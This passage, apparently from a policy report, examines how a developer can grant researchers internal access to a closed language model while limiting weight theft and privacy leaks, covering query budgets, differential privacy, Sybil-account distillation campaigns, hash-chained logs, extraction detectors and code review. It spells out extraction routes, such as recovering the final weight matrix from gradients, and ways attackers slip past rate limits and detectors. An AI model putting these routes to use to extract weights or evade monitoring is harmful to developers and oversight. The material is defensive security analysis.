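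Researchers cannot get results about a single prompt, just as under the aggregate-only rule. Rare events are also hard to detect. If a feature is active on five prompts out of 100,000, noise of 10 hides it, and collecting more prompts helps only if more of them activate the feature. A researcher who suspects what triggers the feature can write a thousand variations of the trigger and get a clear result. But finding a behaviour that nobody has thought of in customers' conversations may depend on noticing the one conversation where it happened, which differential privacy hides.

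## How large should a query budget be, and does it hold when accounts combine?

Noise and rounding protect less as a researcher collects more answers. Repeating a query often enough can average the noise away, and 160,000 well-chosen reports of a probe's accuracy can reveal a complete activation. A query budget caps the total that a researcher may receive. Its effectiveness depends on what the server counts and whether people can get around the cap by pooling answers from several accounts.

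### What the server counts

The same four answers look very different under three ways of counting. The last column assumes that the prompts are private.

| Answer | Queries | Bits | Privacy loss (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe, with noise | 1 | 16 | 0.1, for example |
| One exact activation | 1 | 160,000 | Unlimited |
| Gradient of the logit for "Rome" (a row of the final matrix) | 1 | 160,000 | 0 |
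| Gradient for all the weights | 1 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | Unlimited |

Queries are the easiest to count, but one query can return two bytes or 2 TB. A limit on model runs also restricts some honest studies much more than others. A sweep of interventions takes 320 runs for one pair of prompts, so a limit of 1,000 runs would end the study after three pairs. In *Big Bird*, Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2025) reject this kind of limit for a system that lets advertisers measure their sales without tracking individual people. Most requests in that system use up no privacy, because most people who see an advertisement never buy the product. A fixed cap on requests would therefore either block honest advertisers or be so high that attackers could stay below it.

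Bits are a better unit than queries for a budget meant to protect weights. By the counting bound, answers that total 1 MB cannot reveal more than 1 MB of information about the weights on average, whatever the researcher asked. The server has to count log messages and errors too. A budget in bits still can't protect the hidden width, which takes only 14 bits to state.

Privacy loss is the right unit for noisy answers about private prompts, but it doesn't measure what answers reveal about the weights, so releasing the row of the final matrix uses none of the privacy budget. A developer that wants to protect both its weights and its customers' conversations therefore needs a budget in bits for the weights and another in ε for the conversations, and should stop answering when either runs out.

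### Budgets and rate limits

A rate limit caps how much a researcher may receive per day but not in total, so it can only slow a theft. Under the earlier cap of 5 GB a day, 10 GB could be taken in two days and a terabyte in 200. The delay is useful if the developer notices the theft or retires the model in the meantime. Tlaie and Farrell recommend limiting bandwidth partly because large-scale theft is easier to detect when it is slow.

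Attackers can adapt to a rate limit by spreading out their requests. Tholoniat and colleagues make this point about advertising, and add that small advertisers may have honest reasons to use their whole budget in a burst. Safety evaluators have such reasons too, because they often get access only shortly before a model's release. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, and warn that rate limits on commercial models may prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. At 1,000 runs a day, an evaluator could run complete sweeps of 15 prompt pairs in five days.

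A developer can combine a budget with a generous rate limit. If someone steals the login of a researcher with a 10 GB budget, a limit of 1 GB a day gives the developer at least ten days to close the account before the thief uses up the budget.

### One per cent of a terabyte

For the terabyte model, a budget of 1% comes to 10 GB, or 500,000 activations of 20 KB each.

| Study | Data returned | Compared with 10 GB |
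|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 10,000 probes | 20 KB | Fits easily |
| 1,000 sweeps of interventions, each averaged over many prompts | 640 KB | Fits easily |
| All activations for 500 prompts of ten tokens | 10 GB | Just fits |
| 100,000 activations for training probes elsewhere | 2 GB | Fits |
| A finished dictionary for one layer, with a million features | 40 GB | 4 times too large |
| Five million activations for a small dictionary | 100 GB | 10 times too large |
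| 500 million activations for a typical dictionary | 10 TB | 1,000 times too large |

Most studies need either far less than the budget allows or far more. Researchers who need a dictionary would have to train it on the server and leave it there. But the budget allows some work that an aggregate-only rule excludes, such as reading every activation on a few hundred short prompts.

However, a 1% budget isn't inherently safe. An attacker could get the whole final matrix in 2 GB by requesting the gradient of each of the 100,000 logits at the final layer. If the server returned the outputs of linear layers with 10,000 inputs and 40,000 outputs, an attacker could solve for the weights of twelve of them with 10 GB. Nobody has shown what share of a large model's weights a developer could safely lose.

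It makes more sense to base the budget on what the study needs than on the size of the model. One megabyte holds 500,000 16-bit numbers, which is plenty for a study that returns only summary statistics, and it is a millionth of the terabyte. The developer could treat requests for raw activations as exceptions and approve an amount for each one. The difference between the two budgets matters most when several accounts pool their answers:

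| Accounts that pool answers | With 10 GB each | With 1 MB each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% of the model's size | 0.0001% |
| 20 | 20% | 0.002% |
| 100 | 100% | 0.01% |
| 5,000 | 50 times the model's size | 0.5% |

These figures are upper limits. Twenty accounts collect 200 GB of different answers only if they divide the queries among them, and even then many of the answers may be redundant. A hundred accounts with 10 GB each would have as much data as the whole model, but they would still need a method for turning that data into weights. With 1 MB each, a hundred accounts could hold at most a ten-thousandth of the model, however good their method was.

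### How privacy loss adds up

With ε = 0.1, a noisy answer can be at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, times as likely with a given prompt in the dataset as without it. After 100 such answers, these factors could multiply to 1.105^100, or about 22,000, which corresponds to ε = 10. This is the basic composition rule:

total ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

The rule assumes the worst case, in which every answer points the same way as strongly as it can. In practice, the noise makes some answers point the wrong way, and they partly cancel the others. The advanced composition theorem uses this to get a lower total for k answers, in exchange for a small additional probability δ′ that the limit fails:

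total ε = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the first term is about 4.8 and the second about 1.05, so the total is about 5.9, compared with 10 under the basic rule. For fewer than 29 answers at this ε, the basic rule gives the lower total, and the server can use whichever is smaller. If each answer has its own δ, those add up too, so 100 answers with δ = 10⁻⁵ each give a total of about 0.001.

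A total of 5.9 is still a weak guarantee, because someone who started at even odds about whether a prompt was in the dataset could become 99.7% sure. Keeping the total near 1 would require ε = 0.02 for each of the 100 answers. That would add noise of about a quarter of a percentage point to a probe's accuracy on 100,000 prompts, which is acceptable for most purposes, but 24 percentage points on 1,000 prompts.

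Privacy loss accumulates across answers, regardless of who receives them. *DProvDB* (Zhang and He, 2023) describes a database that records the privacy loss to each analyst separately. If all the analysts pool their answers, the combined loss is at least the largest individual loss and at most the sum. For twenty researchers with ε = 1 each, it is between 1 and 20. *Cookie Monster* (2024), a design for measuring advertising, gives each company its own budget and proves that the combined loss to colluding companies is at most the sum of their budgets, or twice that sum if their queries draw on information that the companies have made available to one another.

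### Reconstructing a database from noisy sums

*Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) studies what happens when a database answers too many questions too accurately. The database is a string of n bits, which could record whether each of 10,000 patients has a certain disease. An analyst can ask how many patients in any group are ill, and the server gives the number with some error.

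If the error is never more than 50, an attacker who knew the server's answer for every possible group could look for a candidate database whose counts are all within 50 of those answers. For the group of ill patients whom the candidate lists as healthy, the true count is the size of the group and the candidate's count is zero. Both counts are within 50 of the server's answer, so the group has at most 100 members. The same argument applies to healthy patients whom the candidate lists as ill. Any candidate that fits is therefore wrong about at most 200 patients and right about at least 98% of all patients, even though no answer was exact.

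Dinur and Nissim proved that an attacker can ask about random groups instead of all 2^10,000, which would be impossible. They also proved that the number of groups needed grows only slightly faster than n, and that a computer can find a good candidate in a reasonable time. The attack works if the errors in the server's answers are well below √n, which is 100 for this database. For example, a candidate that is wrong about 1,000 patients will typically miss the true count of a random group by at least 16. Much smaller errors cannot hide that discrepancy over many groups.

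The server therefore has to add a lot of noise or limit the number of queries. In *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, Dwork and Nissim require the total number of queries to grow more slowly than the database. Otherwise, the noise needed for privacy makes the database almost useless. They expected such limits to become more realistic as databases grew.

The result applies directly to private prompts. If a researcher can choose a group of prompts and the server reports how many of them activate some feature, its answers are the same kind of sum. Fixed groups block the attack because the researcher can't choose which prompts to combine.

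Much less of the result applies to weights, because an attacker can't ask for the sum of weights 3, 17 and 42. Most answers depend on the weights through many nonlinear layers, and there is no known efficient way to recover all the weights from those answers. The exception is linear layers, whose weights an attacker can solve for even from noisy outputs.

Correctly guessing one patient's diagnosis can harm that patient, but a handful of correct weights is of little use to a thief who wants a working model. With model weights, it is also much easier to keep the number of answers small relative to the number of unknowns. A million probe accuracies would be a lot for any study, but the terabyte model has a million weights for each one.

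### One attacker with many accounts

Sybil accounts are accounts that one party controls while pretending they belong to different people. There are no public reports of attackers using them to collect a closed model's activations or gradients. In the documented cases, attackers collected text outputs to train a model that imitates the original, a practice usually called distillation, so these cases are evidence only of how many accounts an attacker can get.

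Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so the average account would have stayed within a budget of 1,000. One proxy network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' requests.

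The campaigns grew during 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports more than 151 million exchanges between May and July by operators affiliated with Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. If all of them were active, they averaged about six requests a day each, too few to exceed any plausible rate limit.

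OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy publication. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says the companies also spread their requests over several providers and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. One provider's query budget would not count the data an attacker collects through another. Better detection can help, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data harvested from Claude by 90% to 99%.

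A programme for internal access would be much harder to flood with fraudulent accounts, because an email address and a credit card would not be enough to sign up. If it had thirty research teams, the developer's staff could check each person. But vetting does not rule out fraud. In February 2026, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it called "the pathways most commonly exploited for setting up fraudulent accounts".

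Identity checks make each extra account harder to create, since the attacker needs a convincing identity and not just a disposable email address. They are less effective against stolen accounts. The proxy services that Anthropic describes often used login credentials stolen from legitimate companies, so checking the account's owner would have turned up a real customer.

A budget for each institution would prevent a university department from getting fifty budgets by registering fifty students. Anthropic does something similar when it tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against all of them together. But organisations can pretend to be separate, as MiniMax did when it ran a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. Institutional budgets would also be unfair to large universities, where unrelated research groups would have to share an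 allowance that a small institute gets for one team.

### Researchers who share their data

Researchers can defeat individual budgets without deceiving anyone. Coauthors combine their results, other teams request more data to replicate a finding, and many journals encourage authors to publish what they collected. If twenty groups each published a different 10 GB of activations, anyone could download 200 GB, or 20% of the terabyte model's size, without having an account. Identity checks would not prevent this, because the researchers are who they say they are, and neither would budgets per institution if the groups work at different universities.

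Zhang and He assume that laws or regulations forbid analysts from sharing their answers, and design their system to limit the damage if analysts share them anyway. For research, the developer could forbid only the publication of raw activations and gradients. Researchers would publish their code, statistics and conclusions, and other approved teams could repeat the queries on the server. Readers outside the programme would have to trust those teams. The restriction also relies on people keeping their word. Charnock and colleagues list confidentiality agreements and accounts that expire automatically among the available safeguards, but an account's expiry prevents only further downloads.

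The developer can reduce the harm from sharing by storing each answer and returning the same one whenever anyone repeats the query. Twenty accounts that request the same 500,000 activations then hold 10 GB of distinct data between them instead of 200 GB. Replication also uses none of a shared budget, because the second team receives only what the first already has.

If the server adds noise, stored answers also stop researchers from pooling their results to average it away. Without stored answers, twenty researchers who each received the same count with independent noise of 20 could average their results and reduce the noise to about 4.5.

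A developer may want to give more accurate answers to the researchers it trusts most. It could add noise of 10 for a trusted researcher, then add further independent noise of 17.3 to that answer for everyone else. The second answer has total noise of √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20. Anyone who obtains both answers learns no more than they would from the first alone. Zhang and He use this method for Gaussian noise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release*, extend it to other kinds of noise and keep each analyst's answer about as accurate as a separate answer with the same ε. The privacy loss for any group that pools its answers is then the largest individual budget in the group, not the sum. *Private Lossless Multiple Release* (2025) also studies how to give different analysts different accuracy without extra privacy loss or noise.

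This protection applies only if the server recognises that two queries are the same, and changing one prompt in a set of 1,000 makes them different. Zhang and He partly solve this problem for databases by storing noisy tables, such as counts of employees for each combination of age, gender and education, and using them to answer many different queries. A server could do the same for a fixed set of prompts and features, but not for every probe or intervention a researcher might invent.

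Separate budgets for private prompts can leak information even if researchers neither share answers nor know one another. Tholoniat and colleagues prove this for systems that combine individual budgets with a shared limit. For example, many researchers might measure how often a feature is active in customers' conversations, and each might run a follow-up that uses much of the budget only if the figure is high. The shared budget would then run out sooner when the figure is high. A newcomer whose query the server refuses could infer that the figure was probably high, even though the refusal used none of the newcomer's own budget. In the worst case, the excess privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of researchers. This matters much less for weights, because a refusal reveals at most one bit.

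### One budget for everyone

A global budget covers all accounts together, so it limits what any group can pool, whether its members are Sybils, coauthors or strangers who download one another's data. It also covers indirect leaks like those Tholoniat and colleagues found, which is why they chose a global limit for their system.

Early users can exhaust a shared budget. Zhang and He give the example of an outside analyst with low privileges who queries first and leaves nothing for the company's own staff. An attacker could also do this deliberately to block other people's research. In one example from Tholoniat and colleagues, the global budget is ε = 4 and each company's budget is 0.5, so eight fake companies could use up the whole global budget.

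Tholoniat and colleagues solve this by tying the budget to real users' actions. Each time a user clicks on a link, only two or three websites can start drawing on that user's budget, however many websites the attacker owns. The draft web standard for measuring advertisements has adopted their design. A research server has no clicks to count, but the developer could tie the budget to approved studies, so that a team would gain nothing by opening more accounts. Zhang and He would give each analyst a share of the budget that depends on a privilege level from 1 to 10.

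With a global budget of 10 GB for the terabyte model, the developer could set aside 1 GB for a thousand studies that return only summary statistics, at 1 MB each. Another 4 GB would cover 200,000 raw activations for studies that require them. The remaining 5 GB would be a reserve for replications and unforeseen safety problems. The developer should probably not allocate these shares alone, because it could use a shortage as an excuse to turn away its critics.

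A global budget for weights also has to last a long time. For private prompts, the developer can switch to a new set and start a new budget. But researchers keep the answers they already have about the weights, so a budget that resets every year is a slow rate limit. A new version of the model does not necessarily justify a reset either. If it is a fine-tuned copy of the old one, most of its weights will have barely changed, and the old answers will still reveal a lot about them. The developer would have to carry the old total over, and could start again from zero only after training a new model from scratch.

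## Can logs tell extraction from research?

A query budget limits how much a researcher can take, but it doesn't separate theft from honest research below that limit. If the server also logs every query, someone can check whether the answers a researcher has received are adding up to a copy of the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions to guard against model theft, and monitoring for anomalies to catch stolen logins.

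### What to record

Charnock and colleagues describe audit trails that record who connected to a server, which files they opened and which operations they ran. A log of internal-access queries needs more detail, because the same researcher can use the same system to request two bytes or 2 TB. For a sweep of interventions averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it helps to find |
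|---|---|---|
| Identity | Researcher, institution, approved study, login location | Stolen logins, accounts that pool answers |
| Code | The exact script that ran | Functions that hide data in a result |
| Inputs | The 1,000 prompt pairs | Repeated queries, sets that differ by one text |
| Places read or changed | 32 layers, ten tokens | Attempts to solve for a particular layer |
| Answer | 320 numbers, 640 bytes | Progress towards the budget |

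The server should log failed queries too, since a few error messages can reveal the number of layers. The log should record the code, the inputs and any random numbers, which are enough to recompute an answer if a dispute arises. It should not store complete activations, because that would give an intruder a second place to steal them from.

### Chained hashes

An intruder might edit the log to hide a theft, and a developer might edit it to discredit a critic. Chained hashes make such changes visible. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. In a chained log, each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash:

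hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Suppose someone changes entry 500 of a 10,000-entry log so that a 20 KB answer appears as two bytes. Entry 500 no longer matches its hash. If they replace that hash, entry 501 no longer matches its own hash, and so on to the end of the log.

Someone who controls the server can recompute all 9,501 hashes in less than a second. The developer therefore has to send the latest hash to someone else at regular intervals, for instance to an outside auditor every night. A rewritten log would end in a different hash from the one the auditor holds.

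The chain cannot reveal a query that the server never logged. If every answer came with a signed receipt containing the hash of its log entry, an honest researcher could prove that an entry was missing, but a thief would not report it. Separate equipment could detect a thief's missing entries by counting the bytes leaving the server and comparing the total with the log.

### Distances between queries

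The best-known early method for detecting extraction looks at how a customer's queries are spread out. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) developed it in *PRADA* for image classifiers, when attackers usually started with a few real images and generated many artificial variations. For each new image, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest earlier image that the classifier put in the same class. An honest customer's distances should roughly follow a bell curve, while an attacker who always changes images by a similar amount produces spikes. Once it has 100 distances, PRADA calculates W, a standard statistic that is close to 1 for a bell curve, and raises an alarm if W falls below a chosen threshold.

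On a model that recognises handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 to 140 queries. It detected a third attack, which began with thousands of random images, after 5,560. None of the simulated honest customers set off an alarm.

Attacks on the traffic-sign model were harder to detect. At a threshold that caused no false alarms, PRADA missed one of the four attacks completely. A stricter threshold caught it after 440 queries, with false alarms for only 0.1% of honest traffic. That figure excludes queries from a self-driving car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. Those near-identical pictures set off many false alarms.

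PRADA also depends on attackers using artificial images. *D-ADD* (2025) finds PRADA unsuitable for later attacks that query a model with ordinary images from an unrelated collection.

### Coverage of the input space

Another method estimates how much a customer could have learned, however the queries are spread out. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) applies it to decision trees, which classify an input by testing its features in sequence. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf, which covers a box-shaped region of the possible inputs. For every customer and leaf, the monitor records the lowest and highest value of each feature that the customer has tried. These limits define a smaller box inside the leaf's region. The monitor adds up the volumes of the smaller boxes and reports what share of the tree the customer has covered, giving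 more weight to common classes.

The monitor can also combine several customers' boxes. In one test, ten simulated attackers each sent 1,000 queries. A single attacker covered 28% of the tree, three together covered 51% and five together covered 69%. Checking every possible group of five among 1,000 customers would take about 8 trillion comparisons. The monitor instead starts with the customer who has covered the most and repeatedly adds the one who increases the group's coverage most, which takes about 5,000 comparisons. Kesarwani and colleagues simulated only attackers, so they give no false-alarm rate.

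Two queries at opposite corners of a leaf's region count as covering all of it. That is reasonable for a decision tree, which has the same output throughout the region, but not for a neural network.

For a language model's linear layers, a developer could use a similar measure that counts independent observations. The server has access to every input it has used, so it could report that a researcher has 4,000 of the 10,000 observations needed to solve for a layer, or that two researchers have 7,000 between them. This would measure how much of the layer they could recover, not whether they intend to, because an honest study that recorded the same vectors for 100,000 tokens would also reach 100%.

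### Comparing accounts

A developer can detect some extraction campaigns only by comparing accounts. In Anthropic's example, a single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is collecting training data. The accounts that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as coordinated because it used several types of account.

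Anthropic published no detection or false-alarm rates with these cases. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news article about the company's later defences, reports that one classifier, which blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack.

### Newer work on language models

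Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare whole batches of text queries. Their detector turns each query into a vector that represents its meaning, then compares a batch of 1,500 queries with samples of past honest traffic. The score is

average similarity within the batch + average similarity within the honest sample − 2 × average similarity between the two

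The score is near zero if both sets come from the same kind of traffic. The detector sets its alarm threshold by comparing samples of honest traffic with each other, so the developer needs no examples of attacks.

In tests on 14 combinations of attack and honest traffic, the detector caught every batch that consisted entirely of attack queries and raised false alarms on 0.3% of honest batches. It caught 94% of batches in which 10% of the queries came from an attacker, and 59% when that share was 5%. It needed large batches. In a related test with 10% attack queries, detection fell from 94% to 5% when the batch size was cut to 100. Attackers who adapted their queries to the detector were somewhat harder to catch, but their copies of the model were less accurate.

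When applied to text, the original version of PRADA flagged 52% of honest users and 49% of attackers, so its alarms did not help tell the two apart.

### When research looks like extraction

Juuti, Kesarwani and Liu and their colleagues all tested their detectors on requests for predictions or text. None of them tried internal-access queries, and there are good reasons to expect worse results there:

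| Pattern in the log | Why a researcher might do it | Why an attacker might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading every layer | To find where the model stores a fact | To collect data on every layer's weights |
| Artificial or random inputs | To search for inputs that make the model fail | To get independent equations |
| Near-identical prompts, many times | To change one word and see what happens | To average away noise or isolate one text |
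| Many gradients | To find which parts of the model affect an answer | To read rows of the final matrix |
| Several accounts with the same queries | To replicate a result | To pool answers from Sybil accounts |

The evaluation methods that Tlaie and Farrell list would produce most of these patterns. These methods include inputs designed to confuse the model, gradient-based searches for backdoors, and attribution patching, which they recommend for repeated debugging.

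A sweep of interventions on the Colosseum prompt would very likely set off PRADA. All 320 runs use the same prompt, so nearly every query is at distance zero from an earlier one. The researcher is in much the same position as the self-driving car. Liu and colleagues' detector would also raise an alarm if its sample of honest queries came from ordinary customers, few of whom send hundreds of sentences about landmarks.

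Using past research as the honest sample would help, but an access programme with twenty or thirty teams produces little traffic, and a new research method may not resemble any of it. The sample could also include an attacker's queries. Liu and colleagues found that the false-alarm rate rose to 63% when 5% of the honest sample came from attackers. In a programme with twenty equally active teams, one dishonest team would be enough to reach that share.

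The model's answers are a better guide to weight theft than the queries. A sweep that returns 640 bytes can contain little of a terabyte model, however suspicious it looks. A request for 100,000 gradients at the final layer deserves attention even if the prompts are ordinary, because the answers contain the whole final weight matrix.

A developer can also compare the log with the approved study. If a researcher proposed to test probes at layers 20 to 30 but then requests outputs from every linear layer, the developer can see the discrepancy without a statistical model of honest research. Researchers often change direction when they find something unexpected, so the discrepancy justifies asking the researcher about it but doesn't prove theft.

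### Twenty false alarms for one thief

Suppose 1,000 researchers use a server and one of them is trying to extract the model. A detector catches 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 2% of honest researchers. It will flag about 20 of the 999 honest researchers, and it will probably flag the attacker too. Anyone it flags has only about a 1 in 22 chance of being the attacker:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.02 × 999) ≈ 4.5%

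Lower false-alarm rates make a large difference:

| False-alarm rate | Honest researchers flagged | Chance that a flagged researcher is the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 4.5% |
| 0.3% | 3 | 24% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 49% |

The same detector would be much more useful on a commercial service with many fraudulent accounts. If 100 of 1,000 accounts belonged to attackers, it would flag 95 of them and 18 honest customers, so 84% of its alarms would be right. Vetting researchers improves security by reducing the number of attackers, but it also makes each alarm less likely to be right.

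The rates in the table apply to one check per researcher, whereas Liu and colleagues' 0.3% false-alarm rate applies to each batch of 1,500 queries. A sweep averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs takes 320,000 runs, or 213 batches. If false alarms were independent, a researcher who sent 100 batches a year would have a 26% chance of at least one, and about 260 of 1,000 such researchers would be wrongly flagged. In practice, false alarms would probably recur for the same researchers, those with unusual methods.

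A second check can remove many false alarms if it relies on different evidence. For example, the developer might investigate only flagged researchers who have also received an unusually large amount of data. If 10% of honest researchers and 95% of attackers receive that much data, and the two checks are independent, the 20 false alarms fall to two and the chance that a researcher flagged by both checks is the attacker rises to 31%.

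### Blocking or asking

An automatic block stops an attacker within seconds, but with the 2% detector it would also lock out 20 honest researchers. Losing two days could ruin a pre-release evaluation that has less than a week to run. The developer could also use a block as an excuse to cut off a critic.

Asking the researcher takes much less time. If each enquiry takes an hour, the developer spends about 21 hours to find one attacker among 1,000 researchers. A researcher who ran a sweep can explain it in a sentence and point to the code in the log. An enquiry can also uncover a stolen login, because the real owner will say they did not send the queries. The developer should telephone or meet the owner, since an intruder could answer a message sent to the account.

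An attacker can keep extracting data during an enquiry. With a rate limit of 1 GB a day, they could take 2 GB during a two-day enquiry, which is enough for the final matrix in the terabyte model. With a total budget of 1 MB, they could take almost nothing more. A sensible compromise would be to pause only raw activations and gradients during the enquiry and keep returning summary statistics. Immediate blocks make sense for events with few innocent explanations, such as the same login being active in two countries at once.

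Commercial services have less reason to ask first, because they have millions of customers and often don't know who those customers are. According to 许, Anthropic imposes stricter usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's reasoning. Since September 2026 it has also charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. The charge makes repeated attempts expensive, but it also falls on the few legitimate customers whose requests are blocked by mistake.

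### Deterrence and the developer as reader

A log may discourage theft even if no detector analyses it. A researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement knows that the developer could later show exactly which activations they received. If a stolen layer turns up elsewhere, the developer can use the log to narrow the suspects to people who received enough data to reconstruct it. Like the agreement, the log does little to deter an intruder with a stolen login. Hurel and colleagues call for data on how well access controls work in practice, and there is little evidence yet on deterrence.

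The log can also protect researchers. Someone accused of copying a model could use the log to show that they received only 640 bytes. If a developer disputes a damaging result, researchers can use the log to show which code and inputs produced it, as long as an outsider holds the hashes.

But a complete log contains the evaluator's whole test, including the prompts, labels and scoring code, and the developer could use this test to train the next model to pass it. The log may also contain prompts that got past the model's safeguards, which would be valuable to an intruder. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidentally exposing evaluation data and results as high.

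One remedy is to split the log between the developer and an outside auditor. The developer would see identities, layers and byte counts, and the auditor would keep the code and inputs and open them only after an alarm. The developer could use the byte counts to enforce a budget and the layers to detect many departures from the approved study. Liu and colleagues' detector needs the text of the queries, so the auditor would have to run it.

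Alternatively, the log could contain only a hash of the inputs. The researcher would add a long, secret random string to the inputs before hashing them, because otherwise a developer that suspected a particular public test set could hash it and compare. If the developer later had questions, the researcher could reveal the string and the inputs, and the developer could check that they matched the log. Either arrangement keeps the test out of the developer's permanent records, but on an ordinary server the developer can still read the prompts while the model processes them.

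## What can review of the researcher's code catch?

In code review, someone reads a researcher's code before it runs and can refuse to run it, whereas a log lets the developer examine the code only afterward. Review also makes it safer to let researchers write their own functions, because a careful reader can notice, for example, that a function returns the model's hidden width instead of a probe's accuracy.

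### From mock data to a released result

Reviewing researchers' code is an older practice than AI audits. At the US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, vetted researchers work with confidential government data on a secure computer, hand their code to an analyst and leave without their results. If the code passes review, an employee runs it and sends them the output.

OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* proposes a remote version called a flexible query API. An ordinary API offers a fixed set of functions, so the company has to employ engineers to extend it whenever researchers ask a new kind of question. As *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* points out, a company could also turn down an unwelcome audit by saying that the extension would cost too much. With a flexible query API, the researchers write the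 new function themselves. PySyft works like this:

1. The developer puts the real asset, such as a dataset or model, on a server, along with a mock version that has the same structure but invented values.
2. The researcher downloads the mock version and uses it to write and test code.
3. The researcher submits the code and describes the question it should answer.
4. A reviewer on the developer's staff reads the code, tries it on the mock version and may ask for changes.
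5. The approved code runs on the real asset, and the researcher downloads the result, sometimes after a further check.

The developer can also run the code before deciding. In OpenMined's *Part 4*, a chapter of the PySyft tutorial, the reviewer runs the function on the real data and sees the result before approving the request. This helps the reviewer catch an answer that reveals too much, but it also lets a developer reject a request because the answer is embarrassing.

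### A search through a private training set

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried this procedure with OpenMined on a language model's training data. According to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, the project tested whether an evaluator could determine, without reading the data, if the model had been exposed to dangerous knowledge about certain biological agents. The project used three fairly harmless agents as stand-ins: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV).

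EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but the UK's AI Safety Institute supplied some from a private collection that often mentioned the agents. The evaluator studied the mock data, wrote a keyword search, tested it and submitted it for review. The search used a standard score called TF-IDF, which is high when a word is frequent in one document but rare in the others.

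The approved search flagged about 60 documents. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary to the evaluator, but not the documents themselves.

| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents that the search found |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

The search was good enough to show that the training data contained the agents. But the organisers could calculate these percentages only because they already knew which documents were relevant. In a real audit, the evaluator might receive only a count of flagged documents and never learn that eight out of nine matches for RSV were false alarms. EleutherAI advises evaluators to measure how well a method works before they run it remotely. It also suggests that a developer could release a few sample documents to help the evaluator understand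 the errors.

The collaboration lasted several months, but EleutherAI does not say how much of that time went into review. The project showed that the procedure works between willing partners, but it did not test whether a reviewer would catch a dishonest evaluator. It also did not involve a model's internals, although EleutherAI suggests extending the method to activations and gradients.

### Permitted operations or ordinary Python

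A program can do the review if researchers may use only a short list of operations. Suppose they may read an activation, copy it into another run, apply a probe and average the scores over 1,000 texts. Each request is a graph of these operations. The program can follow every path from an activation to the output and reject the request if any path does not go through the averaging step. This takes less than a second, and the program applies the rule the same way every time.

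NNsight's original format suited this kind of check. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that the library saved each intervention graph in JSON, a text format that another program can read without running the experiment. They contrast this with Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool that runs arbitrary code. They consider it unsafe for several users of such a tool to share one copy of a model, so each user needs their own, which is expensive.

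NNsight has since moved towards ordinary Python. In January 2026, when the library was at version 0.5, Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) changed it to send the researcher's functions to the server as source code. Researchers can also send their own modules (separate files of code) with a request. By November 2026 the library was at version 0.8.4, and its package page told users to "write ordinary Python". This doesn't endanger the open models on NDIF, but the developer of a closed model would have to review every module as well as the main script. The January changes also let a remote run send part of its work back to the researcher's computer, so the developer would have to control that route too.

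| | Permitted operations | Ordinary Python |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Only combinations of the listed operations | Almost anything |
| Review | Automatic | Mostly by people |
| Waiting time | Seconds | Hours or days |
| Leaks that review can miss | Those that depend on a clever choice of inputs | The same, plus leaks hidden in the code |

Automatic checks work less well on Python because what a script does can depend on values computed while it runs. A checker that searches for the name of a forbidden function will miss a script that assembles the name from two halves. No program can correctly determine for every possible script whether the output will contain a secret. A checker therefore has to reject some harmless scripts or accept some harmful ones.

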